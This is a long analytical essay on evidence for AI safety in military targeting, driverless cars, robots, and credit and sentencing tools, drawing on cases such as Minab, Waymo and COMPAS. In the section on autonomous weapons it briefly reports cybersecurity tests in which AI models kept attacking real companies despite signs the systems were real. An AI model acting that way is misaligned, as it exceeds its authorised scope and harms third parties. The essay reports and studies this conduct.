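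On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in the city of Minab. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from 157 (a UN mission) to 175 (Defense One, 2026). The evidence that a US missile hit the school is strong. Just Security, a legal journal, identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, which no other country in the war is known to operate. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and attributed the strike to outdated targeting data. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility in September (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026).

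AI's role is in dispute. Officials told The New York Times that Claude does not directly create targets and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Former officials made the same case in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Investigators found that an analyst's note about changes at the site had gone unheeded and that computer systems had not exchanged information, according to a Los Angeles Times story summarized by The Decoder. However, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. These accounts are compatible, because software that works as designed will recommend a school if its database lists the building as part of a military base.

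Human approval did not provide an independent check. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target, as Semafor notes. If the software and its human reviewers rely on the same wrong record, both will make the same mistake. The pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, may have made such errors harder to catch, though planners can prepare many targets long in advance. At a hearing in September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

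Another possible cause is that the administration ended a Pentagon program in 2025 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials say the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year, though this can't now be tested. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, and the UN mission saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but no court has ruled on either claim.

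Investigators also can't estimate the campaign's error rate from one strike. If one target record in a thousand was out of date, 13,000 targets would include 13 such errors. To estimate the real number, investigators would have to examine a sample of all the strikes, including those that drew no attention.

### Unreliable weapons or dangerous delay

Two days before the campaign began, Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused a Pentagon demand. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the department would contract only with AI companies that accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei objected to the weapons use because he considered frontier AI systems, the most capable general models, "simply not reliable enough". He supported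 partially autonomous weapons such as those in Ukraine and accepted that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defense.

The statement contains no failure rate or test result. Anthropic knows its models better than outsiders do, but it also has a reputation to protect. Better evidence came later from the incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, in which its models kept attacking real companies despite signs that the systems were real. A weapon that kept attacking despite signs that its target was a school would be very dangerous. Those incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, though, and the models had received false information about their surroundings. Rabanser and colleagues' finding that agents are poor at telling which tasks they have failed also supports Amodei's claim, because an unsupervised weapon has only its own signals to determine when to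 stop. Neither result is much evidence about a small vision network that guides a drone to a tank, and Amodei's claim about frontier systems does not cover such networks.

The Pentagon holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It argues that military AI is a race, but it estimates neither risk. Its position can be true, depending on how likely a serious hidden fault is, which is what tests are supposed to show. Suppose a missile defense system would save two lives a month and further testing would take six months, so 12 people would die during the delay. If there is a 5 percent chance that the tests would reveal a fault that would kill 100 people, testing would save five lives on average, fewer than would be lost by waiting. If the chance is 20 percent, testing would save 20 lives on average, and the delay would be justified. The calculation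 also leaves out who bears the risk. Delay endangers soldiers who lack the system, while the system's errors may kill civilians who had no say in the decision.

A third argument is that automation can spare civilians. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, states that automated target identification can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". The passage describes a possibility and includes no measurements. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose during Maven's early use in Somalia, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This undercuts claims of a proven benefit but doesn't show that AI caused the increase. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, so comparing the years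 before and after cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

The argument is stronger for software used to find reasons not to strike. Such software can be useful at an error rate that would be unacceptable in a weapon. After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. A program that compares new satellite images with old ones might have detected the school's separate entrance. A false alarm would take an analyst a few minutes to check, and a missed school would leave reviewers no worse off than without the program, provided that they don't check less carefully because it found nothing.

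The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court in March, when Anthropic sued after the department designated it a supply chain risk. A ruling on that designation would not establish how reliable the models are. According to Amodei, Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, but the department had not accepted. Directive 3000.09 already calls for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomous weapons. A published threshold and a test against it would give both sides a measured failure rate to argue about, but Amodei's statement and the January strategy mention neither a threshold nor a test.

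## Operating limits: driverless cars and robots

A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work. For a driverless shuttle, that might be twelve named streets in dry weather at up to 40 kilometers an hour. A taxi company can choose its streets, hours and weather, but an army has to fight where the enemy is. Robotaxis belong to what the engineering society SAE International calls Level 4, meaning the car does all the driving with nobody ready to take over, but only within its operating domain.

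Suppose a network misses one pedestrian in 100,000 in dry weather and one in 1,000 in heavy rain, and that 2 percent of its encounters with pedestrians happen in heavy rain. The overall miss rate is

0.98 / 100,000 + 0.02 / 1,000 ≈ 3 in 100,000.

Two thirds of the misses happen in the rain, so a company that parks its cars during heavy rain avoids most of the misses and loses little business. A narrow domain also makes test results more informative, because testers can sample twelve streets far more thoroughly than a continent. Limiting speed makes late detection less dangerous, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that brakes at 7 meters per second squared needs 29 meters to stop from 20 meters per second and 7 meters to stop from 10 meters per second.

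The limits work only if the car can tell when it is about to cross one. In June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A domain also lists only the conditions that someone thought of. One defined as "dry city streets in daylight" still includes parades, loose horses and school buses.

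### One hazard, three standards

Three standards divide the safety work on driverless cars. ISO 26262 covers harm from faults, meaning electronics or software that don't work as designed. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even when every part works as designed. UL 4600 covers the argument that the whole vehicle, including the people and services that support it, is safe enough. For example, if a driverless car fails to brake for someone pushing a bicycle across an unlit road, ISO 26262 applies if a fault was the cause, and ISO 21448 applies if every part worked as designed. UL 4600 applies in both cases.

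Under ISO 26262, engineers look for malfunctions that could cause the failure. A camera cable may work loose, or a stray particle may flip a bit in the memory that holds the network's weights. They grade the hazard from A to D by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the driving situation arises, and how likely the people involved are to prevent the harm. A fast, unpreventable collision in a common situation gets a D, which brings the strictest requirements. The engineers might add a check on the camera signal, memory that corrects flipped bits, and a second computer that can stop the car. The braking controller's engineers planned for a broken sensor wire in the same way.

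None of this helps if the camera, memory and computer all work but the network mistakes the person for a bush. ISO 21448 calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency, and it calls the circumstances that expose it triggering conditions. Here they are the darkness and a bicycle that hides the person's outline. Once engineers know about these conditions, they can train the network on more night scenes, add a lidar, or lower the speed limit on unlit roads. The standard also requires them to look for hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about. They can judge how many remain only by how rarely further testing finds a new one, and, as with any rare event, a reliable estimate takes a lot of testing.

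UL 4600 requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and have it independently assessed. The standard lists topics the argument must cover, such as who cleans the sensors, what remote staff do, and how the company would find out that one of its assumptions was wrong, but it sets no passing score. For the unlit road, the developer might state how often it expects such encounters and the minimum distance the car should keep from the person, then compare both figures with data from cars in service.

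### Tempe and San Francisco

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, although none of its parts had broken. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 100 meters away, roughly four times the car's braking distance. But every time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

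The software recognized that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then withheld braking for a full second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms from causing sudden stops. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-installed emergency brake during automated driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Engineers could have examined each of these choices without understanding the network. They missed the combined effect of the unstable label, which used up most of the time for braking, and the delay, which used up the rest.

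In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and lost track of the woman, who was under the car. The car then pulled over to clear the lane, as Cruise had designed it to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

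Pulling over is a sensible response to most collisions, provided nobody is under the car, which a human driver would check without being told. The earlier comparison of predictable and rare failures depends on a safe fallback, and at Cruise the fallback caused some of the harm. California suspended the company's permits that month. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators that left out the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

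### What the robotaxi record shows

Waymo, which has by far the largest published record, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crash count with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages. The intervals come from the standard method for counts of rare events and leave out any uncertainty in the human rate.

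| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, expected | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and Waymo weights it toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It doesn't adjust for time of day. None of the cities covered gets much snow.

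Two weaknesses in the data could not account for the result. For the injury row, Waymo also raises the human figure to correct for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The serious-injury row depends on police reports that Waymo has to request, and Waymo marks a case as unknown until the report arrives. Even if three more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90 percent.

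The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a fleet could beat it without driving as well as a sober person in a new car. Insurance claims allow a partial check. According to studies summarized in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general over 25.3 million miles, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. The insurer Swiss Re did this research with Waymo.

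The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). From crash reports for 2021 to 2024, it counted only crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The overall reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage figures.

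These averages combine many versions of the software. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study that found an 80 percent reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The reduction is about the same over 38 times that distance, so the updates in between have not made the fleet noticeably worse on average.

Waymo itself says its cars have not yet driven enough miles to support a claim about deaths. Kalra and Paddock's shortest test required 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo has driven almost exactly that far. If none of its three most serious crashes had been fatal, the upper limit on its death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, the same as the human rate they used. If two were fatal, the limit would be 2.3, or twice the human rate. Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever caused it. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco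 killed someone when it hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The large reduction in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely only if the two have similar causes.

US companies must report crashes to federal regulators but not the miles they drive, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS researchers counted ten police-reportable crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but outsiders cannot calculate its crash rate without knowing its mileage. Ten crashes would be a better rate than Waymo's if Zoox had driven ten million miles, and about eight times worse if it had driven one million.

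A buyer cannot assume that other driving software performs as well as Waymo's. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous scenarios. Because Autoware is not a commercial taxi service, the result is weak evidence about Waymo's competitors, but it shows that outsiders can find such failures before a system carries passengers.

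### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which describes the car crossing in front of the bus near children who were getting off and then passing the extended stop arm.

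In its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no known trouble around school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and moved on. The hazard came from combining an old rule with a new prediction method, not from a faulty part. Side effects like this make evidence from earlier software versions hard to reuse.

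Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and updated every car between November 5 and 17. By then the company knew of 12 traffic citations for this behavior over about seven weeks. NHTSA reported that the fleet drove two million miles a week, which works out to about one citation per 1.2 million miles. This rate seems low because cars seldom meet a school bus that is loading children. The rate per stopped bus would be more useful to parents, but the recall notice does not give it.

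The problem continued after the update. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. This time, a human error that the software fix could not have prevented led to the same result as in the autumn.

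The weather that morning was clear, the road was dry, and it was daylight, so a domain defined by place and weather would not have excluded the case, though one defined by time could have. Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents by late November and had asked Waymo to stop driving when buses pick up and drop off children. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo refused, according to *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* by Philip Koopman, an engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to suspend service when its software repeatedly breaks a traffic law.

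In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

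Waymo and the NTSB report no collision in any of these cases, so the table of crashes does not include them. A fleet can have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still have a failure mode that endangers children in particular. No one predicted this one. The engineers found it because the company monitored its cars and other people had cameras on the buses.

### What regulators accept as proof

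No US federal rule requires a company to prove that its driving software is safe before using it on the road. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against standards for brakes, lights and crash protection, and NHTSA can demand a recall if a defect appears later. Some states, including California, require permits. Under the federal approach, much of the safety evidence therefore comes from vehicles already on the road, contrary to the argument's first premise. That may change. An outline that NHTSA submitted to a UN working group in October lists a safety case and validation methods as possible chapters (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

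Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be approved before use. The government must be satisfied that a vehicle can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The government's safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot services before then.

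On June 24, 2026, the UN adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as their starting date. The rules take the form of two instruments because countries belong to two different agreements on vehicle rules. One is a global technical regulation, which the United States can adopt through its own rulemaking. The other, UN Regulation 185, lets countries that apply it recognize each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object in a notice issued on July 30.

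The UN rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life and to monitor vehicles in service. Manufacturers' test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The rules require a safety case instead of a single measure of performance, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The draft also required that a system drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

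Nobody has crash statistics for careful drivers alone, because police records don't show how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo's crash comparison therefore doesn't show whether its cars meet the standard in the British and UN rules. For that, the company simulates how an alert, unimpaired driver would respond to the same conflict and compares that with its own software's response. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they interpret the standard, and accepted that their interpretations may differ. Two companies could then meet the same legal requirement with evidence that isn't comparable.

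The European Union comes closest to setting a numerical safety limit. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk and show that their vehicles meet them. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative value. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles an hour, that is 750 million miles, almost three times the distance in Waymo's entire record. Manufacturers seeking approval for a new vehicle therefore have to rely mainly on simulation, track tests and analysis.

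### Robots that nobody has to trust

Factories have used powerful robots for decades without proving that their software is correct. In the simplest arrangement under ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots (last revised in 2025), a fence surrounds the robot, and a switch cuts power to the motors when someone opens the gate. The switch and its circuit must typically have less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The program that moves the arm doesn't have to be this reliable, because it has no control over the switch.

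Where people and robots share a space, a scanner can replace the fence. It has to stop the robot before a person can reach it. Suppose the scanner and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and an arm moving at 1 meter per second then needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 meters to stop. A person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 0.8 meters in that half second, while the arm covers 0.1 meters before it starts to brake and 0.2 meters after. The smallest safe distance is

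0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 meters,

plus a margin for measurement errors and an outstretched hand.

If the task requires contact, engineers limit the robot's speed and force so that a collision does not injure. The method treats the body as a spring with stiffness k. A robot that hits it at speed v produces a peak force of about

F = v × √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body.

The published values for the chest are a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per meter, a mass of 40 kilograms, and a limit of 280 newtons for a brief impact. For an arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms, μ is 8 kilograms, so the highest permissible speed is

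280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 meters per second.

These calculations use masses, speeds and stopping times, and nothing about the software. Their results are the same whether the arm follows a fixed program or a neural network, provided that a separate safety controller enforces the limits. Here the argument's second premise helps the certifier, because a model of the machine and the human body is enough to show the limit of the harm, without a model of the network.

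### Learned policies and humanoids

The method works less well when contact is not the main danger. A slow, weak arm can still spill boiling water on a child or put bleach in the wrong bottle if it is controlled by a learned policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "clear the table" into movements. Engineers must assess a gripped knife separately, because the force limits assume blunt contact. They can keep such objects out of a factory robot's reach, but a home robot has to handle whatever is there, which makes its operating domain very hard to specify.

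Learned policies also remain unreliable in places where they were not trained. In 2025, University of Pennsylvania researchers ran more than 300 trials of a leading open policy in their own laboratory, and the robot got less than halfway through its tasks on average. In that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 household tasks in a simulated home, the winning entry earned 26 percent of the available credit. More varied training helps, and the company Physical Intelligence reported in April 2025 that a policy trained in about 100 different homes did nearly as well in a new home as one that had been trained there.

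Those results are more than a year old in a fast-moving field, and most failed tasks hurt nobody. But a robot could succeed 99 times in 100 and still be unfit to act as its own safety device. At ten tasks an hour, it would fail once every ten hours on average. If only one failure in a thousand were dangerous, it would fail dangerously once every 10,000 hours, about 100 times the usual limit on the rate of such failures in a robot's safety circuit.

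Humanoid robots undermine the method itself. An ordinary arm is safe without power because its brakes lock. A robot on two legs stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance, so it may fall when someone presses the emergency stop. If it weighs 60 kilograms and its center of mass is 0.9 meters above the floor, the energy available in a fall is

60 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 530 joules.

The arm in the previous example carries about 2 joules at its highest permissible speed. The humanoid could crouch or sit down before the power goes off, but reaching that safe state depends on working software, often a trained network. That software becomes part of the safety system and needs the evidence of reliability that the fence made unnecessary. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must balance actively. Until engineers have a safe way to stop such robots,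 the simplest protection is to keep people at least a body length away, which defeats much of the purpose of a humanoid.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027, also treats safety systems differently from other systems. An independent body, rather than the manufacturer, must assess any safety component whose behavior is "fully or partially self-evolving" through machine learning, including one built into a machine. Self-evolving control systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

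A learned policy running a factory arm behind a conventional fence would not trigger this independent assessment, because the policy performs no safety function. A network that keeps a humanoid from falling on someone arguably does perform one. But developers usually freeze the network's weights before sale, and manufacturers may argue that a frozen network no longer evolves. If that reading prevails, the independent assessment would not cover some of the networks that people's safety most directly depends on.

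## Reasons and unequal errors: credit and sentencing

Credit and sentencing decisions harm people directly, so nothing protects a loan applicant or a defendant from software errors the way a fence protects factory workers from a robot. There is often no safe fallback either. A robot can stop without hurting anyone, but a lender that turns down every doubtful applicant will refuse many people who would have repaid.

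A lender never sees when it has wrongly refused someone who would have repaid, because that person never gets a loan. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the lender accepts 700, and 35 of those (5 percent) default. Among the other 300, anywhere from none to all might have repaid. To find out, the lender would have to lend to some of them at random. If it lent to 100 and 80 repaid, about 240 of the 300 would probably have repaid.

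Even then, the 240 refusals might not be faults in the model. If the lender earns $10 on a loan that a customer repays and loses $60 on a default, it breaks even at a default probability d where

10 × (1 − d) = 60 × d, so d = 1/7 ≈ 14 percent.

A lender that follows this rule refuses everyone with a 20 percent risk of default, although four out of five of them would have repaid. Even if the model estimates every risk correctly, the lender can still wrong most of the people it refuses.

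Courts have the same problem, because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant could have been released safely. Researchers can partly fill the gap by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who handle similar cases. But court records show arrests, not crimes, and police make more arrests where they patrol more.

The argument's third premise applies to rare failures and changing conditions. Wrong refusals of credit are hard to measure even though they are common, because the lender never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. More records from the same lender don't help, because they are missing the same information.

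### Where lenders and courts use deep networks

COMPAS, the best-known tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, is not a deep network, and neither are many credit models. Some credit models are scorecards that add up points, and others are gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees.

*Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes nuFormer, a deep learning model that the Brazilian digital bank Nubank uses for credit decisions on more than 100 million customers. It combines 291 conventional features, such as average spending, with a network of 330 million weights that reads each customer's raw transactions. It predicts which customers will fall behind on payments after getting a higher credit limit.

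In tests, nuFormer's discrimination score was 1.25 percent higher than that of the boosted trees it replaced, enough to raise a score of 0.80 to 0.81. Nubank's engineers estimated that this was three times the gain from a typical successful update. In a smaller comparison, removing the transactions lowered the score by about 1 percent, while removing the conventional features, which people had designed, lowered it by almost 3 percent, so the conventional features still mattered more.

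By spring 2026, Nubank was using nuFormer for credit cards in Brazil and Mexico and for unsecured loans in Brazil, according to *Nu Holdings Ltd. Reports First Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026). Other companies have similar networks. *CADENCE* (2026) describes PRAGMA, a network that developers at the financial company Revolut trained on 24 billion banking events and adapted to credit scoring. That doesn't mean Revolut decides loans with it, so Nubank remains the clearest case.

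The deep networks that courts use are mostly language models. Of 112 US federal judges who answered a survey cited in *From Process to Evidence* (2026), more than 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their work, and 30 percent had used one for legal research. Chinese courts go further, with systems that analyze facts and propose sentencing ranges, officially as aids to judges, according to the University of Oxford. Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that a system built on language models helped each judge there handle an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and that dozens more cities are to adopt it. Those figures don't show whether the decisions were right. Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak are piloting a system, not necessarily a deep network, that recommends sentencing ranges from similar past cases,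 according to *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026).

Deep learning makes several existing problems worse. A lender can name a conventional feature in a refusal letter, but may have no name for a pattern spread over hundreds of purchases. Purchases can also reveal a customer's religion or illness even if the lender has deleted those fields. Retraining on the same data can produce different networks with equal accuracy, and these could refuse different people only because their random starting weights differed.

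Timing is a problem for any credit model. Nubank has to wait six months to learn whether a customer has fallen behind. It can't train on the most recent half year, so it compares new transactions with the training data to detect distribution shift. In its checks, Nubank also found that early repayments of installment purchases had changed the dates on old transactions, which leaked information from after the decision into the data. A model trained on such data performs better in tests than it will in use.

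### COMPAS and the Loomis case

COMPAS is made by Northpointe, now called equivant. It bases its scores on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, reported that the company would not disclose the calculations.

Eric Loomis challenged that secrecy in Wisconsin. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent, and the judge mentioned his high COMPAS score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that nobody can contest a score whose formula is secret.

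In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers behind the score and that the judge had other grounds for it. But the court ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. According to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, they may treat it as one factor in choosing alternatives to prison, judging whether supervision in the community would be safe, and setting the terms of probation. Every score must come with written warnings, including that the formula is secret and that studies have questioned whether such tools overrate the risk of minority defendants.

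A judge who is warned to treat the scores with caution still doesn't know which ones are wrong. The company could have ended the secrecy simply by publishing its formula. If the scores came from a deep network, publishing its weights would do little to help a defendant challenge them.

So far, such scores seem to have changed little. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It points out that even an accurate recommendation does little if judges routinely disregard it.

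### Why errors fall unevenly

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, ProPublica, 2016) compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. "Flagged" means that COMPAS rated the person medium or high risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, according to the records | 51% | 39% |
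| Flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Flagged among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. The developer, equivant, objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that these error rates do not account for the different rates of reoffending in the two groups. It argued that the tool was fair because flagged defendants in both groups reoffended at about the same rate, as the second row shows.

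The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why the two sides could not both get what they wanted. Her result uses four quantities:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flags.
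- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend whom the tool misses.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. The other (1 − p)N do not reoffend, and the tool wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR of those. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV) / PPV.

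Solving for FPR gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. If the base rate is 0.5, it catches 325 of 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 217 of the other 500 people, or 43 percent. If the base rate is 0.4, it catches 260 of 400 reoffenders and wrongly flags 173 of the other 600 people, or 29 percent. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but the false positive rates differ by 14 points.

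A court could lower the first group's false positive rate to 29 percent and keep PPV at 0.6, but only if the tool missed 57 percent of that group's reoffenders instead of 35 percent. Someone has to make the moral and legal choice of which inequality to accept.

The identity holds for any method of sorting people, including a judge's intuition. A deep network can shrink the gap in false positive rates only by predicting better. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the two rates would be 10 and 7 percent. No method has come close to that accuracy in predicting reoffending.

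ProPublica's data also contained an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had kept some reoffenders whom a consistent two-year cutoff would have excluded, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting this barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the second only from people who did. PPV, the share of flagged people who reoffended, depends on both groups. By the identity, if the error rates stay the same, PPV falls from 61 to about 52 percent. The correction leaves ProPublica's main finding intact but makes the tool look worse than either side had claimed.

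Dressel and Farid (2018) tested how much the tool adds in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They recruited people online and gave them short descriptions of 1,000 of the same defendants, including age, sex and criminal history. The majority vote of 20 people was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. A formula with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, did equally well. The participants also wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, 37 percent against 27, although the descriptions left out race. When base rates differ, the identity makes some such gap hard to avoid.

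The human result is weaker evidence because the volunteers learned after each guess whether they had been right, which judges seldom do. *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) found that statistical formulas did better than people who got no such feedback. The two-input formula is more informative, because it suggests that the available records contain little further information that a more complex model could use.

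### What a refused borrower can find out

US lenders must tell refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal in an adverse-action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear. The commentary sets no number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

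A lender using a scorecard can choose which reasons to give by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just pass. Suppose an applicant gets 60 points for debt, 120 for payment history and 20 for length of residence, and the averages are 100, 150 and 25. The shortfalls are 40, 30 and 5, so the lender's letter lists debt and payment history. The lender need not explain how either factor counted against the applicant, so an accurate letter may still not tell the applicant what to change.

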